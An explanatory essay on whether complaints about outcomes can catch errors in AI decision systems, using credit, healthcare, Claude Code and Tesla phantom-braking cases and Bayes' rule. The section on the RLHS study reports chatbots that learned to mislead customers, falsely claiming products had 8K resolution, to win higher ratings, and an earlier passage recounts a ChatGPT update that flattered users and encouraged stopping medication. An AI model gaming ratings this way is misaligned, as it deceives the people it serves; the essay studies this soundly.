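# Whether complaints about outcomes still catch errors when people cannot judge an AI's reasoning

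## What is an outcome complaint, and how can it reveal an error?

Banks, insurers, welfare offices and online platforms use AI systems to make decisions about individuals, or to advise the staff who make them. The people affected often cannot tell whether the reasoning behind a decision was sound, but they may still see that the result was bad and object. An outcome complaint is a complaint, appeal or report based on the result a person experienced, without criticism of how the system reached the decision.

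Suppose a self-employed courier asks a bank for a loan to replace her van. The bank's AI system estimates how likely she is to repay, the estimate is below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses her. Its letter lists two reasons, "length of residence" and "age of automobile". She doesn't know how the system weighed them, or why her van's age should count against her when she is trying to replace it. But she paid off her last loan without missing an instalment, and she believes the refusal is a mistake.

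A letter like this can satisfy US rules. Both phrases come from the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on notices of refused credit. It requires a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal, but not to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender must list the factors the system actually used, even if the applicant may not see how they relate to creditworthiness.

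A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. *Explaining Credit Scores*, by Langenbucher and Bauer, recounts that when she asked the firm for her score, the figure she received indicated excellent creditworthiness, and the firm withheld further details as trade secrets. She went to court. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the CJEU, the EU's highest court, the firm must describe the procedure it actually applied clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. She had reason to complain even before that ruling, because the refusal contradicted the score she had been given.

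The courier, too, can complain based on the result alone, an advantage because it requires little from the person complaining. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), which deals with laypeople facing unfavourable decisions, covers only fully automated ones. When an employee decides with a model's advice, the person would also have to understand how the employee interpreted that advice. The courier can report that a reliable borrower was left without a loan without understanding either the model or the loan officer.

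### From a bad result to a corrected decision

A complaint reveals an error only after several steps. The affected person notices a bad result, blames the decision for it and files a complaint. A reviewer, the person or body that judges whether the complaint is justified, then investigates. Finally, the decision-maker corrects the case or finds a fault that affects other cases too. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) called the first three steps "naming, blaming, claiming". They wrote that only a small fraction of harmful experiences become disputes, and that most drop out early, before any institution hears of them.

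Their example of a failure to notice is the shipyard worker who installs insulation for ten years and takes trouble with breathing for granted. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when workers stopped taking such trouble for granted. A refusal letter is harder to miss, but a borrower whom the bank approves at too high a rate may never learn that similar borrowers pay less. Errors in the person's favour are even less likely to prompt a complaint. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) labels a decision positive when it benefits the person it concerns. A false positive in that sense, such as a loan to someone who will default, gives the borrower nothing to complain about when the loan is made. Outcome complaints therefore mainly reveal errors that hurt the people who could report them.

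Next, the person has to connect the bad result with a decision that somebody could have made differently. The courier might blame her own irregular income, or she might blame the wrong cause. AI systems that assess loan repayment or welfare eligibility are already in use, but the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) describes them as less visible in public discourse than facial recognition in policing. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 90% of the 3,513 UK residents in that survey had heard of police facial recognition, while only 18% knew of AI for welfare benefits. Someone who does not know that a model played a part can still complain, but she will probably describe a careless official, and the reviewer will look for that official's mistake.

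Many people with a grievance tell their family but never file a complaint. US health insurance gives a rough idea of how many complaints are lost this way. *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023*, a news release from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims that year and that enrollees rarely appealed. This does not prove that many errors went unreported, since some patients may have stayed silent because the denial was correct. Still, the effort of filing plainly matters. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) lists plain-language notice of the right to contest, easy filing and support for affected people among the conditions for a working complaint channel.

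Whoever reviews a complaint must be able to tell whether it is right. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a rule-based tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess who qualifies for welfare. Complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case, who may have accepted the tool's mistake. An ombudsman who took up the matter would find that the municipality's impact assessment mentions "legal tests" before deployment but does not describe what they involve. Such gaps show why *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also requires that reviewers have guaranteed access to the record. Some institutions also resist complaints outright. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) classifies their responses to people who contest AI systems, which include denying responsibility, downplaying harm, restricting the ways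 people can contest and delaying.

Even a successful complaint may correct only one case. The Dutch municipality did not track error metrics for Avola, and in its impact assessment it dismissed errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. De Troya and colleagues argue that if staff handle complaints one by one, they may overlook a systematic error and never ask the developer to fix it. These failures are scenarios from a safety analysis that drew on interviews and workshops with eight participants. The analysis identifies where a complaint channel can fail but does not measure how often this happens.

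### Correcting one case, finding a wider fault

The courier's complaint can get the decision about her reversed. It can also help to expose a fault that affects other people. For example, the system might mark down everyone who drives an old vehicle for a living. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, include both aims among the purposes of contesting AI decisions. They warn that systemic harms may go unaddressed unless somebody aggregates individual complaints. They also accept that signals based on outcomes can support a partial challenge when no full explanation is available.

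Correcting the courier's case takes a finding about that courier. The evidence for a wider fault is instead that couriers complain more often than expected, and no single complaint has to be proved. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that one bad experience does not by itself imply a problem with the system, but an accumulation of similar ones may.

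Dai and colleagues compare two American schemes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that the bureau's complaint database has prompted, although academics have found troubling trends in it. In the national reporting system for vaccine side effects, by contrast, officials look for side effects that are reported unusually often after a particular vaccine. Pooled reports helped to establish that the raised risk of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination was limited to younger men.

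Something similar, though improvised, happened with ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI updated the underlying model, and users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later, OpenAI withdrew the update. Users did not need to know what had changed inside the model to report the problem. But the fault affected almost everybody and made for entertaining posts, and Dai and colleagues doubt that complaints about subtler failures affecting a small group would spread in the same way.

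A complaint can do either job without doing the other. The bank may approve the courier on appeal without changing its model, or it may correctly uphold its refusal and still learn something from her complaint and similar ones taken together.

### Wrong in fact and wrong on the evidence

Whether the bank was wrong to refuse the courier depends on what "wrong" means. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two senses. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, but when the courier applies, nobody can observe whether she would. A decision is wrong in fact when it does not match the truth about the person, as when the bank refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who defaults. The paper's term for this is "normatively incorrect", because the decision fails to achieve what the bank's own principle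 calls for.

The bank cannot see that truth, so it relies on recorded information, such as income and credit history, and sets a threshold, such as a 90% chance of repayment. A decision is wrong on the evidence, or "epistemically incorrect", when it differs from the decision that correctly recorded information would support under that threshold. This can happen because the model estimated the probability badly or because the file contains a mistake, such as a court judgment against another person with the same name.

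Suppose the courier's information supports an 80% chance of repayment. Refusing her is then right on the evidence. Yet about eight of every ten applicants like her would have repaid, and refusing those eight is wrong in fact, even if the bank applies its rule flawlessly. An approval can also be right on the evidence and wrong in fact, as when a young applicant with a high salary gets a loan, loses her job and defaults. Freiesleben and colleagues give an extreme example of an error that no review of the evidence could catch, in which all observable evidence counts against an applicant who would later win the lottery and repay.

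A decision can also be wrong on the evidence but right in fact. Suppose the information supports a 95% chance that the courier will repay, and the estimate for her fell below the threshold only because of the namesake's court judgment. Refusing her is then wrong on the evidence. But if she was going to lose her biggest client in the spring and default, the refusal is right by luck.

Both senses take the bank's aim and threshold as given, so neither covers the ethical objection of an applicant who thinks 90% is too strict. In an outcome complaint like the courier's ("I would have repaid"), the applicant claims that the refusal is wrong in fact. A reviewer can usually check only the evidence, because the bank never lent to her and so nobody can observe whether she would have repaid.

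### Counting complaints and errors

An invented count is enough to define the terms that describe how well complaints find errors. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 decisions.

| | Person complains | Person does not complain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct decision | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

The error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that lead to a complaint, here 30 in 100, or 30%. The false complaint rate is the share of correct decisions that lead to a complaint, here 45 in 900, or 5%. These complaints are called "false" because the decisions were correct, though most of those 45 people may sincerely believe that the bank erred. Positive predictive value is the share of complaints that concern a wrong decision, here 30 in 75, or 40%.

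Low sensitivity means that errors go unreported, as 70 do here. Low positive predictive value means that reviewers spend much of their time on correct decisions. Both figures also depend on what counts as "wrong". The courier with an 80% chance who would have repaid belongs among the 30 if the table counts decisions that are wrong in fact, and among the 45 if it counts decisions that are wrong on the evidence.

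A real bank knows only the bottom row of the table. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* notes that decision-makers do not ordinarily know the right decision for each case; if they did, they would not need a model. The bank cannot fill in the other rows from its reversals, because a reviewer may reverse a correct decision or uphold a wrong one. A random audit, which checks randomly chosen decisions whether or not anyone complained, can estimate the missing rows, at least for decisions that are wrong on the evidence.

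As a system becomes more capable, it makes fewer errors, so the top row shrinks, while the number of people unhappy with a correct decision may hardly change. The positive predictive value then falls by an amount that can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The system's reasoning may also become harder to judge, for the loan officer and the reviewer as well as the courier. The courier may then be able to assess only the result of the decision, at a time when a smaller share of complaints about results is justified.

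## When can people recognise a bad result without following the reasoning?

A person who cannot follow an expert's reasoning can often still tell whether the expert's work succeeded. A driver who doesn't know how an engine works can tell whether the car starts after a repair. If people can judge the results of AI systems in the same way, those affected can keep catching errors even when nobody can follow how the systems reach their decisions.

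### How expert knowledge becomes common knowledge

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none that she trusts, so she cannot judge their answers herself. Goldman thought the experts' past records might be her best evidence, but she seems to need the knowledge she lacks to score those records.

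His solution is that a novice may be unable to judge a statement at one time but able to judge it easily at another. He calls the statement "esoteric" while only experts can judge it and "exoteric" once novices can too. For example, ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. If someone keeps making predictions like this and they keep coming true, novices can infer that she knows something they don't, without learning what it is.

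An untrained person can also judge a repair or a medical treatment by its result. She usually cannot say what will fix a broken air conditioner or cure a patient, but she can see whether recovery follows a treatment and whether it comes faster than it does without one. Goldman adds that success is unlikely to be luck when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor chooses a medicine that helps from among tens of thousands.

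Goldman uses this check to decide whom to trust, but it can also expose failure. If the eclipse predicted for Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 doesn't happen, everybody there will know that the prediction was wrong without having to find the error in the calculation. How much a single failure proves depends on the field. Astronomers can calculate eclipses precisely, so one wrong prediction suggests a mistake, but a medicine that cures nine patients in ten will fail some patients even when the doctor was right, on the evidence, to prescribe it.

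Goldman did not claim that novices can often use track records. A juror who hears two expert witnesses cannot leave the courtroom to look into their past cases. People affected by AI systems are sometimes better placed because they deal with the same system repeatedly. A commuter builds a record of her car's driver assistance within a week. But the courier, who applies for a loan every few years, has almost no record of the bank's system.

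### Fields that offer no such check

In some fields, non-experts may never be able to check the answer. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen divides fields into obvious and subtle ones. In an obvious field, an ordinary adult can see whether the experts succeed, as when an axe-thrower hits the target. In a subtle field, it takes expertise to tell good results from bad. Number theory is one of Nguyen's examples, because an untrained person can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage.

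People can sometimes check a field they cannot judge directly through another field that relies on it and has obvious successes and failures. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anybody can see whether a reactor works. A "cognitive island" is a field with no check of its own and no link to a field that has one. Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples. People with bad moral judgement will not recognise good moral advice, so they will tend to choose advisers who share their faults, and the advice will reinforce those faults.

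If a user with cruel views asks an AI system for moral advice and gets cruel advice, the user has no reason to be dissatisfied, so complaints would fail to catch the error.

Nguyen presents islands as an extreme case and allows that there may be no perfect ones. Many checks fall in between, such as checking an accountant's work, which may take some algebra, a common but not universal skill. High-end finance before the mortgage crash was so hard for outsiders to check that it may have worked like an island for a while, and Nguyen suggests calling such a field a "cognitive swamp".

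The objection therefore limits the argument from visible results without defeating it. But some of the checks that Nguyen accepts are of little use to a complainant, because they apply only to a field as a whole. Planes rarely crash, so a passenger has good reason to trust aeronautical engineers in general. That does not help her spot an error in one engineer's calculation. Likewise, a bank's low default rate may reassure its shareholders, but the courier cannot use it to judge whether her own refusal was a mistake.

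### Contesting a result that nobody can explain

Walmsley argues in *AI and the Value of Transparency* that the chance to contest results may be an acceptable substitute when nobody can explain how a system works. Developers can be open about a system's purpose and abilities simply by being honest. "Functional" transparency, an account of the system's inner workings, is much harder to provide. It might explain one decision, such as why a prisoner seeking parole received a risk score of 80%, or how the system generally weighs education against family background.

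Functional transparency is sometimes undesirable. Applicants who learn that a CV scanner favours certain universities can add "Oxford" to their CVs in invisible white text. Machine learning is also useful partly because it finds patterns nobody knew about, so a developer who used only well-understood factors might gain little from it.

People can contest a decision without either kind of explanation. Walmsley writes that "one need not know exactly how a decision was made" to challenge it as mistaken or unfair. Walmsley makes the proposal tentatively and sketches several ways to carry it out. A judge can treat a risk score as one piece of evidence and hear the defendant's objections to it. Developers can ask users about accuracy and fairness while building a system. A system can also learn from objections after its release, as Spotify does when a listener dislikes a suggested song.

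Walmsley recognises that the comparison with Spotify has limits. The listener and the company both want good recommendations, whereas a defendant has every reason to call a high risk score too high, even if it is accurate. For cases like this, Walmsley suggests learning from events that do not depend on anybody's opinion, such as a borrower repaying on time despite a prediction that they would not. A single complaint of discrimination is also hard to confirm, because the decision-maker can often find a plausible defence of one decision. Bias against a whole group is easier to detect, at least in principle, because it appears in statistics.

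### Ratings before and after the outcome

Spotify's listeners also have the advantage of hearing a song before they judge it, whereas chatbot users often rate advice after reading it but before acting on it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the timing of people's judgements matters. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a chatbot's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Someone who gives a rating at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how things will turn out, and a chatbot can make that prediction more optimistic without improving the outcome. Liang and colleagues therefore showed evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement.

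The evaluators in the training stage were simulated too. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers, predicted what would happen to them and judged the advice. The chatbots advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. When the model judged the advice before the outcome, the simulated customers became more satisfied as training went on, but the advice became worse for them. One chatbot told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when neither did.

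Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to try two of the shopping chatbots, one trained with each method. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products without their features. Participants questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers calculated the regret rate from these choices.

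| When evaluators judged the chatbot in training | Participants' rating before the outcome | Participants' rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead. The worse chatbot's rating fell by more than a point once buyers knew what they had bought. A company that collected only the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

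Liang and colleagues also scored each participant. Buying a product that failed the requirement counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying a suitable product as up to 1, depending on the price. Participants who used the worse chatbot averaged −0.16, so on this measure they would have done better to buy nothing. The average with the other chatbot was 0.43.

The experiment made it easy for buyers to recognise a bad result, because participants had a clear requirement and the researchers told buyers whether the product met it. Customers outside an experiment have to find this out for themselves, and may not notice a missing feature until they need it. Participants who bought nothing were told nothing further, so they could not have known if the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

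### Three faults in Claude Code

Programmers can often discover a bad result themselves by running the code. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic, reported that its work had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced these reports to three separate changes.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, from high to medium. On high, some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Internal tests had found that medium gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting more noticeable, but most people stayed on medium, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

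On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to make resuming a session cheaper and quicker after a break of more than an hour. The program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so the model had less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also used up their allowance faster than expected, which Anthropic believes the bug caused too. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the original change.

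In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more, and text between steps to 25 words. Combined with other changes to the model's instructions, these limits made the code worse. Anthropic removed them on 20 April.

Anthropic's internal tests and its employees' own use did not at first reproduce the problems users described. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It occurred only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to find. One of them, a change in how the program displayed the model's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The word limit had also passed several weeks of testing. Staff ran a broader set of tests only when they investigated the complaints, and one of these tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

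The reports were hard to interpret too. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, and together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic later wrote that users who had sent feedback through the program or posted specific, reproducible examples online "ultimately allowed us to identify and fix these problems".

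A user who suspected that the underlying model had deteriorated was wrong about the cause, but had correctly noticed that the results were worse. Regular users could see the decline because they had given the same tool similar work a few weeks earlier. Someone who first tried Claude Code in late March had nothing to compare it with and might have thought the forgetfulness was normal. Anthropic's account does not include the number of reports or how many came from users affected by the three changes. The account is good evidence that complaints can reveal faults that testing misses, but without those numbers nobody can calculate the sensitivity or positive predictive value of complaints.

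### Cars that brake for no reason

Drivers can recognise some faults within seconds. In June 2022 a driver was heading north through California in a Tesla Model Y with cruise control on when the car braked sharply three times within 20 minutes, each time with nothing in front of it. After the third time the driver switched cruise control off and drove on. VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11471539* reproduces the driver's complaint to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

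NHTSA had begun investigating this "phantom braking" on 16 February 2022, after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about the 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y, none involving a crash (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). In a letter to Tesla on 4 May, NHTSA (2022) put the count at 758. The final list has 1,182 complaints, including the one from California (NHTSA, *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, 2026).

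The complaints were similar. Typically, a car travelling at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the report that closed the investigation, some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers could see that the lane ahead was empty without knowing anything about sensors.

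Tesla released software updates aimed at unexpected braking in February and March 2022. NHTSA does not say whether the complaints prompted them. The problem continued after the updates, and more than 400 of the complaints on the final list arrived after the letter in May. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Publicity also affected the numbers, since complaints to NHTSA coincided with news coverage and the opening of the investigation.

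Few drivers complained to the regulator, even about such an obvious event. Tesla supplied records of 25,731 incidents, and the combined total without duplicates was about 25,900. Drivers' complaints to NHTSA made up less than 5% of the known incidents.

NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla. It had identified no collisions, drivers could override the braking with the accelerator, and it judged the demonstrated hazard to be low. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The drivers were well placed to report that their cars had braked for no visible reason, and Tesla's records and updates support their reports. Judging the danger was much harder for them. The Californian driver feared that a car following closely could have caused a collision, but one driver's experience cannot show how often that would happen across 695,000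 cars.

Drivers can notice a fault that leaves no evidence for anyone else to inspect. NHTSA has investigated complaints that the automatic emergency braking in some Honda Insight and Passport cars activated with no obstacle ahead. Honda knew of 412 reports that might be related, and suggested that some customers had not properly understood the system and its limitations. Many drivers who complained to NHTSA said that Honda's dealers could not reproduce the problem.

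### Four conditions for recognising a bad result

Without following the reasoning, people can recognise a bad result only if it arrives soon, they can trace it to the decision, they have something to compare it with, and the error hurts them. These conditions explain why phantom braking was easy to recognise and bad shopping advice was not.

Delay is a problem even when the result will eventually be clear. Almost nobody who heard the eclipse prediction in 2000 will be alive to check it in 2130. People might not find out for 30 years that an AI system's pension advice was bad, and by then the customer may have forgotten it and the company may have replaced the system many times. Other events in those years, such as a stock market crash or a divorce, could also have caused the bad result.

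This makes it harder to trace the result to the decision. Drivers could connect the braking with cruise control because it happened only when the system was on. Claude Code's users could not separate the three changes, but they knew which product had become worse. A job applicant who never hears back has much less information. Software or a recruiter may have rejected her, or there may have been a stronger candidate.

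Drivers could compare the result with the empty road, the shoppers with a stated requirement, and Claude Code's regular users with their own earlier experience. The courier can point to the loan she repaid, but she cannot show how the new one would have turned out.

People seldom complain about errors in their favour. Claude Code's users reported that their allowance ran out too quickly, but they would have had little reason to report a bug that made it last too long. The same applies when the error harms someone else. If a parole board releases a dangerous prisoner because a risk score was too low, the prisoner will not object, and the eventual victim may never learn that the score existed.

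A correct decision can meet the same conditions. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who would have defaulted. He learns of the refusal at once, knows it came from the bank, compares himself with a friend who got a loan, and is worse off than he hoped. The refusal looks to him just like an error, and he may well complain.

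## What happens to complaints when most decisions are correct?

A loan applicant whom a bank refused by mistake may write almost the same complaint as one who would have defaulted. How often the bank is wrong largely determines how many of each a reviewer receives. If nearly all its refusals are correct, and even a small fraction of the correctly refused applicants complain, they can outnumber everyone it refused by mistake.

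### Bayes' rule for complaints

Write p for the error rate, s for the sensitivity and f for the false complaint rate. Among N decisions, pN are wrong, and a share s of those lead to complaints, which makes psN justified complaints. The other (1 − p)N decisions are correct and lead to (1 − p)fN complaints. Divide the justified complaints by all complaints, and N cancels out:

positive predictive value = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

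This is Bayes' rule for the probability that a decision was wrong, given that somebody complained about it. For the bank's 1,000 decisions, it gives the same 40% as counting the complaints.

This example covers 100,000 loan refusals by a bank. It leaves out approvals because few people complain about getting a loan. In it, 30% of wrongly refused applicants complain, as do 2% of correctly refused applicants. These rates are invented, and they stay the same in every row so that only the error rate changes.

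| Error rate | Wrong refusals | Complaints about wrong refusals | Complaints about correct refusals | Share of complaints justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 62.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 1,980 | 13.2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | 1,998 | 1.5% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the bank's errors and the justified complaints it receives both fall by 99%. Complaints about correct refusals rise slightly because there are more correct refusals, so total complaints fall only from 4,800 to 2,028.

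A wrongly refused applicant in this example is 15 times as likely to complain as a correctly refused one, so a complaint multiplies the odds that the refusal was wrong by 15, whatever the error rate. At an error rate of 10%, there are nine correct refusals for every wrong one, and most complaints are right. At 0.1%, there are 999 correct refusals for every wrong one, and only about 1.5% of complaints are right. A complaint is equally likely to be right or wrong when the error rate is one in 16, or 6.25%.

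A complaint is thus no less informative at the better bank. A reviewer there would read about 1,000 randomly chosen refusals for every wrong one they found. Reading only complaints would reduce that to about 68, which is still a lot of files.

Persuading more wronged people to come forward would help them, but it would barely change the proportion of complaints that are justified. If all 100 wrongly refused applicants in the bottom row complained, 4.8% of complaints would be justified. To get back to 62.5% by discouraging unfounded complaints instead, the bank would have to cut the false complaint rate from 2% to about 0.018%, or one complaint per 5,500 correct refusals. AI tools that write the letter could well push that rate up by making complaints easier to file.

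"Wrong" in this table has to mean wrong on the evidence. Better estimates can nearly eliminate these errors, but a bank that requires a 90% chance of repayment will still refuse many people who would have repaid, including most applicants with an 80% chance. Some of the 1,998 people in the bottom row may therefore be right that they would have repaid, even though the bank applied its rule correctly.

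### Why people complain about correct decisions

Some people who complain about correct decisions have had bad luck. When a medicine that usually works fails to cure a patient, the patient can't easily tell whether the prescription was careless or just unlucky. Other people complain because they are disappointed not to get what they wanted.

People also tend to judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew, which psychologists call outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, first tested it on 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania. The students read 15 short medical cases and rated the decision in each from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve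 the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead with it.

The students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had faced the same odds in both versions. Each student rated both versions, spaced well apart, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Even so, across all matched pairs of cases, the students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons and the failed version higher in only 9%.

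Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count when judging a decision. Seven said no, but all seven had rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had shown the same bias.

In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician missed a warning sign. A later experiment in the same paper used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, which gives no warning signs. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

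The original sample was only twenty students, but a larger study replicated the result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, preregistered their hypotheses and analysis and gave the bypass case to 692 people online. This time each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was wider when the physician had made the decision (1.10 standard deviations) than when the patient had (0.77). People seem to be harder on an expert who chose for somebody else, and a bank or a benefits office is in the same position.

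Only 44 of the online participants thought that the outcome definitely or probably should not count in judging the decision, and even they rated it higher when the patient survived.

These experiments did not measure complaints. The participants had nothing at stake, and in the replication the average rating stayed on the "correct" side of zero even after the operation failed. Neither study included a group that rated the decision without learning the result, so the gap between ratings after success and after failure could come partly from success raising the rating, which would not produce complaints.

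Judging a decision by its result is sometimes sensible. Baron and Hershey had to tell participants all the relevant odds before they could call the effect a bias. They accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision for somebody who knows only the outcome. The courier is in that position because she cannot see what the bank's model estimated. Her suspicion becomes weaker evidence as the bank's errors become rarer, but she cannot know how rare they are.

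Many complaints have little to do with whether a decision was right. In *An analysis of complaints about hospital care in the Republic of Ireland*, 48% of 641 complaints reported no harm, and 2% reported permanent injury or death. *Classifying Patient Complaints Using Artificial Intelligence–Powered Large Language Models* covers 1,816 complaints from about 1.7 million primary care visits in 2021, and only 17.5% of the complaints concerned clinical matters. A complaint about a five-hour wait may be well justified, but a reviewer looking for wrong diagnoses still has to read it.

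### How many medical errors do complaints catch?

Medicine is a useful comparison because patients, too, live with the results of reasoning they usually cannot judge. Researchers have also read thousands of patients' records, whether or not anyone had complained, so they can count harm that nobody reported.

*To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) compared 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with four reporting systems: informal complaints, formal complaints, legal claims and incident reports by staff. Physicians reading the records had found 498 adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness that lead to disability, death or a longer hospital stay. Only 18 of these events (3.6%) appeared in any of the four systems. Of the 348 patients with at least one report,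 16 (4.6%) had an adverse event that matched a report.

The 4.6% counts only reports about the same adverse event or a related one. Of the 348 patients with reports, 62 (18%) had suffered an adverse event of some kind, compared with 441 patients (8.2%) in the whole sample. The reports did therefore point towards patients who had come to harm, but in about three-quarters of those 62 cases they were about something else.

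Both headline figures also combine staff reports with patients' complaints, which matched adverse events more often. Staff wrote 353 of the reports on patients in the sample, and 12 of these (3%) matched an adverse event. Patients and their relatives filed 69 complaints and claims, of which 11 (16%) matched. Some people complained through more than one system, so the 11 covered only nine distinct events. Patients' complaints alone therefore caught 1.8% of the adverse events.

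These numbers do not apply directly to an ordinary hospital, let alone a bank. The researchers sampled up to 200 deaths per hospital alongside 200 discharged patients, so the sample had a much higher proportion of deaths than a normal ward. They could not see complaints filed after 2004, the year of the hospital stays. Adverse events are also not always errors, because complications can follow correct treatment.

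Complaints may catch a larger share of the worst errors than of other errors. *Relationship between complaints and quality of care in New Zealand* (Bismark, Brennan and colleagues, 2006) linked hospital records to complaints made to the country's independent health ombudsman. Three of 850 adverse events had led to a complaint (0.4%), compared with two of the 48 that were both serious and preventable (4%). The 4% figure rests on only two cases, but a larger comparison of complainants with other injured patients supports the pattern. The odds of a complaint were 11 times as high after a serious permanent injury as after a temporary one, and 18 times as high after a death.

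In the same comparison, the odds of complaining about an injury were about a fifth as high for elderly patients, and about a third as high for patients of Pacific ethnicity and for people in the most deprived areas. An average sensitivity hides these differences. A system whose mistakes fall mainly on people who seldom complain could look almost faultless if judged by its complaints.

Failure to notice harm only partly explains these low figures. *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events* (Hotvedt and Førde, 2013) reports a survey of 12,984 adults in Tromsø, Norway. About one in ten reported serious consequences from insufficient examination or treatment of their own illness. Although these people had noticed harm and blamed their care for it, only 7% of the men and 14% of the women had complained in writing. Some 40% of the group had considered complaining, and a little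 over a quarter had complained orally. Nobody checked whether they were right about the cause, so these percentages apply to perceived errors and may not hold for real ones.

### How many medical complaints are justified?

*Use of Physician Concerns and Patient Complaints as Quality Assurance Markers* (Gurley, Wolfe and colleagues, 2016) reports on 33 patient complaints reviewed at an American emergency department that had 383,419 visits over seven years. A committee of doctors and nurses traced three of them (9.1%) to a preventable error that had harmed the patient. With so few complaints, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 24%. Another three involved errors that had done no harm. An experienced evaluator had already removed complaints about bills, waiting times, nursing and communication, so the share of all complaints that stemmed from harmful, preventable errors was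 almost certainly lower.

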